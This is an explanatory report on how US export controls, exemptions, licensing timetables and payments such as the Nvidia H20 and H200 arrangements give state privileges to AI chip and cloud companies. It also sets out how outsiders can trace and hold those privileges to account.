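# Export-control exemptions, public money and government access for AI companies: how to judge and check the power they confer

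## State privileges, export controls and accountability: the basic terms

A state privilege is an advantage that a government gives to one named company or a narrow class of companies and withholds from their rivals. AI companies depend on specialised chips, foreign customers, data and very large amounts of capital. Governments have some control over access to each, so they have many chances to favour one developer over another. Most of the public evidence on such privileges comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026.

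Critics of such favours have two opposite fears. One is that a company may gather so much state support that officials can no longer risk disciplining it. The other is that officials may use the support to pressure the company into giving them things that no law obliges it to give. There is also a serious case for selective treatment, because some technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government that treated every buyer alike would have to let everyone have it or no one.

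### Three forms and four channels

Some advantages come from a rule that applies to every firm but happens to suit a few. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. American designers such as Nvidia went on supplying Chinese customers with slightly weaker chips, which the Commerce Department itself said were nearly as good for training AI models (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*). The department tightened the rule a year later. Such an advantage counts as a state privilege only if few firms can use it, and judging that requires looking at the market as well as the rule's wording.

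An exemption is any provision that frees a class of exporters or buyers from needing a licence, whatever the rule calls it. Under the US "validated end-user" programme, for example, approved applicants can receive certain goods without a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that the government removed three Chinese facilities from the programme at the end of 2025. Because the class includes only approved applicants, an exemption like this can come close to the third form, a grant to a named firm. The usual grant of that kind is an individual export licence, which covers only the goods, uses and parties in one company's application. A rival selling an identical product to the same customer must apply separately.

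The form of a privilege affects how easily outsiders can find it. General rules and exemptions normally appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, while a grant to one firm may be recorded only in a letter or a licensing database.

Privileges reach companies through four channels:

- Export permission lets a firm sell or build in countries that its rivals cannot enter, or can enter only later.
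- Money, whether as a grant, a contract, a loan or a government shareholding, cuts the cost of expansion and can reassure private lenders.
- Government compute and data let a firm train or test models on machines and records that competitors cannot buy (compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models).
- Intelligence, such as a warning about foreign hackers, lets a firm protect itself before others know of the danger.

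### How a US export control works

An export control is a rule that requires government permission, called a licence, before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreign places or people. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, including advanced chips. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

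According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for exporters, an exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and a technical description. An item that fits no entry can usually be exported without a licence. If it does fit one, the exporter checks a chart of countries. An "X" where the item's reason for control meets the destination means that the shipment needs a licence.

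A shipment can pass both tests and still need permission because of who will receive it or how it will be used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and exporters must check their customers against it. One section of the EAR, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence even for some fairly ordinary chips if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China.

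If any of these tests calls for a licence and no exemption applies, the exporter files an application. Officials often start their review with a stated presumption of approval or denial. The same section of the EAR sets a presumption of denial for buyers headquartered in China, a presumption of approval for most buyers headquartered in the United States or listed partner countries, and case-by-case review for many other applications. A change in the presumption can therefore be very valuable to an exporter even though the licence requirement stays in place.

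BIS may decide alone or refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The timetable stands in part 750 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*:

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 days from registration |
| Referral | Each reviewing agency recommends approval or denial | 30 days |
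| Operating Committee, if agencies disagree | The committee's chair | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy, on appeal | Majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board, on appeal | Majority vote | 11 days |
| President, on appeal | The President | No limit stated |

A dissenting agency has five days to appeal after each of the three committee decisions. Including those days, the time limits total 90 days, the period within which BIS must settle an application or refer it to the President. An agency that does not respond within its 30 days is treated as having no objection. The clock stops for several reasons, including questions to the applicant and checks on the buyer abroad.

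The legal force of this timetable is less clear than officials and their critics suggest. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by a Washington think tank, traces the limits to a 1995 executive order and describes ECRA as codifying them. But the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections after it, records the "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the order's procedures and should generally take 30 days. Such language is ordinarily not binding.

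The Bureau of Industry and Security may approve an application, often with conditions, deny it, or return it without action. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) reports that the bureau approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that the average wait had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, and blamed the bureau's current leaders (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* confirms the 2025 figure but puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of the increase came before those leaders took office.

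The average does not settle the dispute in the bureau's favour, because it covers only the applications that BIS processed, about 30,500 in 2025, and Warren cites reports that BIS is holding others indefinitely. For a company in a fast-moving market, an early answer may be worth almost as much as a favourable one, so an official who moves one application ahead of others gives that company an advantage without changing any rule.

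### Exemptions, is-informed letters and deemed exports

ECRA allows the Secretary of Commerce to create exceptions to licensing requirements "as warranted" to further the statute's aims. Suppose a rule requires a licence for every fast chip exported to a certain country, but exempts American cloud companies that ship chips to their own data centres there. An American company can start building this month, while a local competitor that wants the same chips for the same purpose must wait for its supplier to apply for a licence and receive it.

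In an is-informed letter, BIS immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without issuing a public rule. Suppose two American firms sell the same uncontrolled component to the same foreign factory. BIS writes to one of them that the factory may be supplying a weapons programme and that further shipments need a licence. That firm must stop shipping until it gets a licence. The other firm, which received no letter, may lawfully take over the order if it does not know about the weapons programme.

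A lawyer quoted in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2023) made the same complaint about real letters, saying that they do not treat everyone equally. The argument for the letters is that they are fast and secret, while a public rule gives a suspect buyer time to stock up. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government does not publish the letters and that they often come before a broader public restriction. Rivals that did not get a letter have only a brief advantage if the public rule follows quickly, but a lasting privilege if none follows. The letters can also bypass the committees described above. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June 2026 letter restricting two models of the AI developer Anthropic had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global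 (2026).

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export. Suppose a chip design company in Texas hires an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. If exporting its design files to India requires a licence, the company needs one before it gives her access to them, even though the files never leave the building. The requirement ends once she becomes a permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the rule does not cover citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people such as refugees.

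AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a quick deemed-export licence can help one laboratory put a new recruit to work before its rivals can. The deemed-export rule may cover more than design files. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a laboratory could break the rule without noticing if a foreign employee drew controlled technical information out of an unreleased model. It remains disputed whether remote access to a model, meaning using it over a network without possessing it, is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

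### Four questions about accountability

Accountability is a duty to disclose and justify the use of power to someone who can review it and impose consequences. Whether it exists in a particular case depends on who can see the grant, demand reasons for it, reverse it or impose a penalty. The ordinary US export licence is subject to some of these checks but not others.

Few people can see an export licence. A law that President Trump signed in August 2025 requires BIS to send two congressional committees a yearly report listing each applicant, recipient, item, value and decision. But Export Compliance Daily (2025) explains that the report covers only recipients that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. It therefore leaves out even a large chip sale to a Chinese company on neither list. The bureau's public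 annual report has even less detail. It records 16 new licences for dealings with Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025 but does not name the exporters.

The government must give reasons mainly when it refuses a licence. BIS must tell the applicant the legal basis for a denial and, where national security allows, the considerations behind it. A reviewing agency that recommends denial must also state its grounds, but part 750 does not require the same of an agency that recommends approval. These rules protect exporters against arbitrary refusal, as Congress intended, but do little to help someone find out why a favoured company got a licence.

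The government can easily reverse a licensing decision, but it is hard for anyone else to do so. Before BIS issues a licence, other agencies can take their objections as far as the President. Afterwards, BIS may revoke the licence, in whole or in part, without notice. An applicant can appeal against a refusal.

BIS can punish exporters heavily. In July 2025 it announced a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, for sales to Entity List companies in China. But nothing in the licensing procedure penalises an official who approves an application for a bad reason. That is left to inspectors, courts and legislators, who often start with little more than a list of questions, like those in Warren's letter, which gave BIS two weeks to answer.

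### Dependence in both directions

A company that needs a favour is open to pressure from the official who grants it. If the official can revoke a licence without notice, the pressure lasts, because a company that has built its business on the licence can lose it at any time. The government may also come to depend on the company for revenue or for technology that its agencies use. At its extreme, this dependence becomes capture, where a public body serves the interests of those it is supposed to oversee.

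Nvidia's H200 sales to China show both kinds of dependence. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25% of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. ECRA forbids any fee for a licence application. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that a 25% tariff on such chips, introduced alongside the new licensing rule, may be a way to collect the money without breaking that ban. Nvidia gained the prospect of a market and the government gained a share of the revenue, so both now have a financial reason to continue the arrangement, whether or not it proves justified on security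 grounds.

### The order of work

The first step in checking a suspected privilege is to find it, and where to look depends on the channel. Export permission appears in chip rules, individual licences and government lists of who may use a model. Money appears in budgets, contracts and share registers. Access to government computers, data and intelligence appears in agreements between agencies and firms. The second step is to estimate what the privilege is worth, because a trivial favour may not justify an inquiry. The last step is to ask the four accountability questions about both the grant and the company's power.

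The remedy may be disclosure to a legislature or an auditor, conditions on the award, a right of appeal or open competition. This choice comes last because it depends on the earlier answers. If secrecy protects a real security operation, for instance, a confidential report to a committee may serve the same purpose as publication, at less risk.

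## How to find which companies a chip export rule exempts

A chip export rule rarely names the companies it favours. It usually requires a licence and then frees whoever meets certain tests, such as having headquarters in the right country or selling chips below a certain speed. To find the beneficiaries, a reader has to apply those tests to real companies, in roughly this order:

1. Find the default, meaning what happens to a company that meets none of the special tests. It is usually a licence requirement with a presumption of approval or denial.
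2. Find the exclusions. Phrases such as "will not apply to", "except" and "provided that" often introduce them.
3. Find the thresholds and convert them into numbers of chips or customers.
4. List the conditions for using each exclusion, and note who must certify that a company meets them.
5. Find the reporting duties, because the reports are the records an auditor will later want.
6. Write down the firms that could pass every test, and the nearest rivals that would fail one.

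A rule in the Federal Register opens with a summary and an explanation and ends with the amendments to the regulations. Only the amendments change the regulations, and they sometimes differ from the summary, so both are worth reading.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. By default, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Even a buyer in a friendly country needed a licence or an exemption, so who could build quickly would have depended largely on the exemptions.

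Some exemptions applied only to certain destinations. A summary on JD Supra, a website where law firms publish notes for clients, lists the eligible destinations, which included Canada, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but no country in South-East Asia or Latin America. For certain transactions, the final recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside those places. If the chips in a shipment exceeded 253 million units of TPP, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

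US export rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations it performs each second with the number of bits in each operation. Dividing a TPP threshold by the TPP of one chip converts the threshold to a number of chips. Nvidia's H100 is rated at roughly 15,800 TPP, so the threshold of 253 million TPP equals about 16,000 H100s. Only very large orders therefore required a certificate to be sent to BIS in advance.

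Other exemptions depended on the buyer. Data-centre operators could seek an approved status if they accepted security conditions. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as giving large clusters of chips to companies and countries willing to take safety and security measures. An operator with a security department and several buildings could have spread the cost of those measures more widely than a start-up renting one hall.

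An approved status, like the validated end-user status described earlier, belongs to a buyer and covers repeated shipments. Comparing successive versions of the list of approved buyers shows which buyers hold the status and which have lost it.

Hardly anyone had to comply with the rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to follow most of it and until January 2026 to follow the rest. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, so for eighteen months the published regulations still included a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce.

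A decision not to enforce a rule can act as an exemption, and it is harder to find than a written one because it may appear only in an announcement. It also leaves companies unsure which neighbouring provisions still apply. Since November 2023, for instance, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at an office in a third country. The Diffusion Rule moved part of that requirement to another section of the regulations. BIS then issued guidance clarifying that the requirement still applied, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains.

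A repeal needs to be read as carefully as a new rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rescission kept one of the Diffusion Rule's exemptions, Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of US controls over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But it removed the control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model. That control had covered only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, so those developers gained most from its removal.

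### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to export advanced chips to China under a default presumption of denial, which meant they would almost certainly fail. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, moved some of these chips to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence for them, and BIS may refuse it.

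Several conditions limit who gets that chance:

| Condition | Sellers or buyers it favours |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Sellers with a chip just under both limits |
| Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50% of US sales of the same chip | Sellers with large American sales |
| No delay to American orders and no diversion of factory capacity from American users | Sellers with spare supply, and American buyers |
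| Customer checks and physical security at the receiving site | Established Chinese data-centre operators |
| Testing of every shipment by an independent laboratory in the United States | Sellers with enough volume to spread the cost |

Few companies sell chips that come close to the performance limits, so the limits are less neutral than they look. The rule gives two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Finding other beneficiaries means checking each rival chip's specifications against both limits, since a chip with modest processing power but very fast memory would not qualify.

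The volume cap further limits which companies benefit. The amendments count all shipments since the chip first went on sale to American customers. A company that has sold 400,000 units of a chip in the United States may export up to half that number, 200,000, to China and Macau. A rival with an equally good chip but only 20,000 American sales may export up to 10,000. A company that designs a chip solely for the Chinese market may export none under this policy, because it has no American sales to count. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding American capability or supply. They also give the largest export allowance to the company with the most American sales.

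According to the summary, the policy covers chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the amendments set no such date. This difference could decide whether a company qualifies. Read strictly, the summary would exclude any chip launched later and protect the products already on sale. A company with a new chip would have good reason to ask BIS which version it follows, and a researcher could look for licences covering chips launched after January 2026.

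American chip buyers benefit without applying for anything. An exporter must certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay an existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips. When supply is scarce, an American AI company therefore goes ahead of a Chinese competitor. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the exporter keeps this promise, because that depends on its order book and its contracts with chip factories. BIS says it will routinely confirm "relevant elements" of these certificates by whatever methods it finds appropriate.

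The data centre's location also matters. An application to export H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China gets case-by-case review, but one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, who will rent access to the chips. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so a seller whose chips are made abroad must bring them into the United States first. The 25% payment that President Trump announced for H200 sales does not appear in the rule.

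The testing condition gives power to a small group of laboratories. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample of its choice from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and the exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they name another. An official could therefore delay an exporter's sales without acting on its licence. A reader would need both BIS's letters to exporters and the notices on its website to find out whether this has happened.

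### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this opening to a 2009 opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows the opening. Under an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so anyone searching its text needs the new terms.

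The Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, wrote the rule together, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it at their direction, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Drafts and meeting records that explain why the rule contains a particular exclusion may therefore be at the Treasury as well as at BIS.

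The rule creates two separate licence requirements, and a company can escape one while remaining subject to the other.

- The five-country requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. It excludes chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided that someone files the required reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.
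- The remote-access requirement covers chips for any foreign data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It excludes "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

Applied to data centres in Malaysia, the two requirements work out as follows:

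| Owner of the data centre | Computing power supplied to Chinese companies | Five-country licence | Remote-access licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | None | Not needed if reports are filed | Not needed |
| American | Above the threshold | Not needed if reports are filed | Needed |
| Malaysian or Singaporean | None | Needed | Not needed |
| Malaysian or Singaporean | Above the threshold | Needed | Needed |

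Even if the American owner in the first row and the local owner in the third ran identical buildings with identical customers and security, only the local owner's supplier would have to apply for a licence. The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company passes the headquarters test, while a Singapore-based firm such as Megaspeed International, which US authorities are investigating over suspected diversion of chips to China, fails it. A local brand may have an American owner, so a reader can look up each operator's ultimate parent in its annual report or the local company register.

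News reports can lead readers to misclassify companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the remote-access requirement as covering data centres in embargoed countries. The rule actually covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries. A reader who relied on the news report would wrongly conclude that the requirement doesn't apply to a Malaysian data centre with Chinese tenants, the main kind of business the rule targets.

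Accounts also differ on who must report when a shipment uses the American exclusion. Stan writes that the exempt companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. If the law firm is right, an auditor who wants to know how many chips an American cloud company received in Malaysia may have to collect reports from several suppliers. The summary of the rule contains no commitment to publish those reports.

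### How many chips make a data centre "significant"

The remote-access requirement applies when a data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from the listed countries. With the same H100 figure as before, the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

An operator could therefore rent out up to 759 such chips to Chinese companies without crossing the line. The number is lower for faster chips. With chips just under the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP, an operator would cross the line at 572.

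Splitting chips between buildings may not keep an operator under the threshold, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Two linked data centres that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies together supply about 12.6 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. A large cloud company with a flexible network may find that easier than a small operator with one building.

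How to count several customers is less clear. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster as power supplied to "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Each uses 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million, which is above it. The operator would need a licence only if the threshold applies to the customers' combined use. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on both the threshold and the method of adding up computing power.

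The exclusion for recommender systems could be worth more to data centres than the threshold. A data centre may keep most of its business if its Chinese tenants run online shops and social media, but it needs a licence if they train AI models. Counting the chips will not show which they do, because the same chips can often do both jobs. Whoever checks the exclusion needs to know what the tenants run.

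Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". An operator with running contracts that got an answer from BIS within those 90 days would have a considerable advantage over a rival still waiting.

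Under a less noticed part of the rule, a factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted one for data centres if BIS has not approved or authorised its designer. The new rule gives designers in the countries facing a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Approved designers, and those in more trusted countries, therefore get easier access to the factories. In any rule, the definitions of words such as "approved" and "authorised" are worth checking, because they may refer to a list of named companies.

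### How the host countries see the exclusion

Malaysia shows how much can depend on a headquarters test. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about 38.9 billion Singapore dollars). Across the whole economy, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with around 38 billion each. The five-country requirement therefore separates US investors from Chinese and Singaporean ones.

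Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply with US rules, could have trouble raising money. An anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen", but this was one person's guess, made within days of the rule taking effect. Together, the two comments suggest looking for the exclusion's value in loan terms and cancelled contracts as well as in chip deliveries.

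Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has accepted the rule for American firms but rejects limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He objects to the unequal treatment. If only American companies can import chips without waiting for a licence, they gain a stronger position in the Malaysian market, and Malaysia has fewer alternatives if they raise prices.

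### Is headquarters a good test of trust?

The rule's overall purpose is security. BIS argues that rented computing power can help train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. These arguments support restricting access, but they do not by themselves explain why American owners should be exempt from the five-country licence.

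The best reason for the exclusion is that US authorities can more easily discipline an American company. They can demand its records, question its executives and seize its assets. A foreign operator with no American business has less to fear, although it could still lose its supply of chips. Licensing every shipment to American companies would also take up staff time at BIS, which already needed about two months, on average, to process an application in 2025. If reports show where the chips went, BIS can let American companies build quickly and focus on buyers it knows less about.

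The argument is weaker as a claim about how American companies behave. Cadence, an American company, broke the rules, and BIS penalised it over its sales in China. The location of an operator's headquarters also doesn't show how well it checks tenants or guards chips at a particular building in Johor. A foreign operator with excellent security must wait for a licence that an American operator with poor security does not need.

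BIS could instead judge each operator by its security, as the Diffusion Rule's approved status was meant to do. A well-run Malaysian company could then earn the same treatment as an American one, but much of the cost of qualifying would be the same for small and large companies. Suppose customer checks, legal advice and audits cost each operator $2 million a year. That is $40 a chip for an operator with 50,000 chips and $4,000 a chip for one with 500. The smaller firm might give up even if its security was just as good. A test based on where a company is headquartered costs less to apply, but foreign firms cannot pass it.

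BIS has published little that helps measure this burden. For the January 2026 rule, it expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Each applicant would have to set out its American sales, its supply position, the buyer's security and a list of remote users. The estimate covers filling in the form but probably leaves out most of the work needed to prepare it. BIS also prepared no analysis of the effect on small businesses, because the law does not require one for such rules.

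The rules do not always favor large companies. The 12 million TPP threshold exempts an operator that rents a few hundred chips to Chinese customers, and the Diffusion Rule's 253 million threshold put an extra duty only on very large orders. There is also a security reason to make small firms bear compliance costs, since a smuggler can use a small company as easily as a large one. The objection about cost is strongest where a condition is expensive and does little to reduce the risk, which has to be judged condition by condition.

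The public comments on the November rule are a good way to check a list of winners and losers. The rule took effect without prior consultation, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 on regulations.gov, under docket number BIS-2026-0628. Companies that expect to lose from an exclusion have a reason to say so and to name the rivals that will gain. They may mark parts of a comment as confidential, but must then also supply a public version.

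## How to follow a chip licence granted to one company

Export rules are public, but BIS normally keeps individual licence files confidential. An outsider therefore has to use other records to find out who asked for a licence, who decided, what the company paid or promised, what conditions apply, and who enforces them. The most useful records are official announcements, legislators' letters, testimony, and the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator.

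These records vary in reliability, so it helps to label each fact:

- Official: a government body or a serving official stated it publicly.
- Sworn: a witness said it under oath. Witnesses can face prosecution for lying, but they may still be mistaken.
- Reported: journalists got it from people they do not name.
- Alleged: a critic or opponent asserts it.

Nvidia's licences for China are unusually well documented because two House committees questioned the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath on 2 December 2026 and published the transcript five days later (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) and *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026) summarise the 183-page transcript with page references.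 Bardella, a former adviser to the House Oversight Committee, is openly critical of Nvidia.

### The H20 and the 15% payment

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume (Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025)). Nvidia announced that it would soon apply for licences and that officials had assured it of prompt approval (Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*). An assurance given before the application is a useful lead because it suggests that someone made the decision outside the ordinary review. A calendar entry or an email may show who. In July, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for a briefing on how the department would handle the applications (House Select Committee on China's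 *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025)).

In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. He said publicly that he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Teter's sworn account is similar. As Bardella summarises it, Huang discussed the fee directly with Trump, who asked how different percentages would affect sales. The President therefore set the price himself, although in the ordinary procedure he is only the last stage of appeal. The White House said the arrangement also covered AMD, Nvidia's main American rival.

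Evans reports that, according to Teter's testimony, the administration expected 15%, but Nvidia would not hand over money that no law obliged it to pay. The company shipped only a few H20s and gave the government no share of the revenue from them. Nvidia had told investors in August 2025 that officials had expressed this expectation but had not published a regulation to put it into effect. A table of government revenue that included the "15% deal" based on the headlines would have recorded money that never arrived. Before counting such a payment, a reader should find the document that requires the company to pay and a receipt showing that it did.

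### The H200 and its conditions

Teter called Huang Nvidia's "ultimate policymaker" and testified that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200 because he believed the older chip could help Nvidia compete with the Chinese chip designer Huawei. Huang and Teter met Trump at the White House on 3 December. Trump announced the sales five days later, more than a month before BIS changed its review policy.

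The two sides then negotiated the conditions. According to Bardella, Lutnick put Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in charge of the H200 terms. Kessler sent Nvidia about ten pages of conditions, which Nvidia's lawyer rejected as unworkable. Teter testified that he then sent a draft to prospective buyers, including the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Alibaba, and worked their edits into a proposal for the government. He also joined a call with US agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

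Consulting the buyers makes practical sense, since no one will sign terms that no customer can meet. But the conditions exist to restrain those buyers, and it is unclear whether anyone without a stake in the sale had a similar chance to comment. One disputed term was the threshold for certain customer checks. Representative Ro Khanna asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to require them only for purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, and said that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. An investigator could settle the matter by comparing Kessler's first draft, Nvidia's proposal and the licences BIS issued.

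Enforcement is the weakest part of the arrangement. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the January rule's customer checks "significant", but Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, warned that the rules would give the Commerce Department a lot of new work (BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*).

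The customer checks and laboratory tests mostly take place before the chips reach China. Teter testified that he knew of no Nvidia checks inside China to verify where the H200s ended up. He could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections, and said he had started none. One listed recipient, Century Litong, reportedly had ties to the defence industry. Teter said he had been unaware of them and believed that Nvidia blocked the company after the press reports.

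*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, explains why checks in China are so difficult. Buyers can redirect chips after import, and shell companies can hide the real owner. Nvidia has software that can show which country a chip is operating in, but it appears to work only on models newer than the H200.

The number of H200s shipped to China is partly known. David Peters, a Commerce official, told Congress that Nvidia had sold none by 24 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). According to Legis1, a House hearing on 14 July brought the first official confirmation that shipments had begun. Teter said that Nvidia shipped a relatively small number before shipments stopped. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese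 buyers to purchase just under a million, but that is a ceiling. Beijing can keep sales well below it by refusing imports or requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as well.

A company may also give money that no licence mentions. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards a White House ballroom (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). She also said that Trump and Lutnick's family apparently held Nvidia shares. Warren asked whether the donations explained the government's leniency but offered no evidence that they did. Teter testified that colleagues had told him of a $25 million donation to the Trust for the Mall, apparently the same as the ballroom pledge, and that he knew of no White House request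 for it. To test Warren's suggestion, an ethics investigator would need the dates of the donations and share purchases, and the names of the officials who knew of them when they handled the licences.

### Are the payments legal?

ECRA bars any fee connected with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from any state. According to Teter, Nvidia held that both prohibit export fees.

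Whether the H20 arrangement complied with ECRA depends on what the 15% was for. A defender could say that it was not a fee for considering the application, because it fell due on a sale, after BIS had made its decision. That argument fails if officials would have refused the licence without the promise to pay. Emails and draft licence terms would show whether they made that promise a condition.

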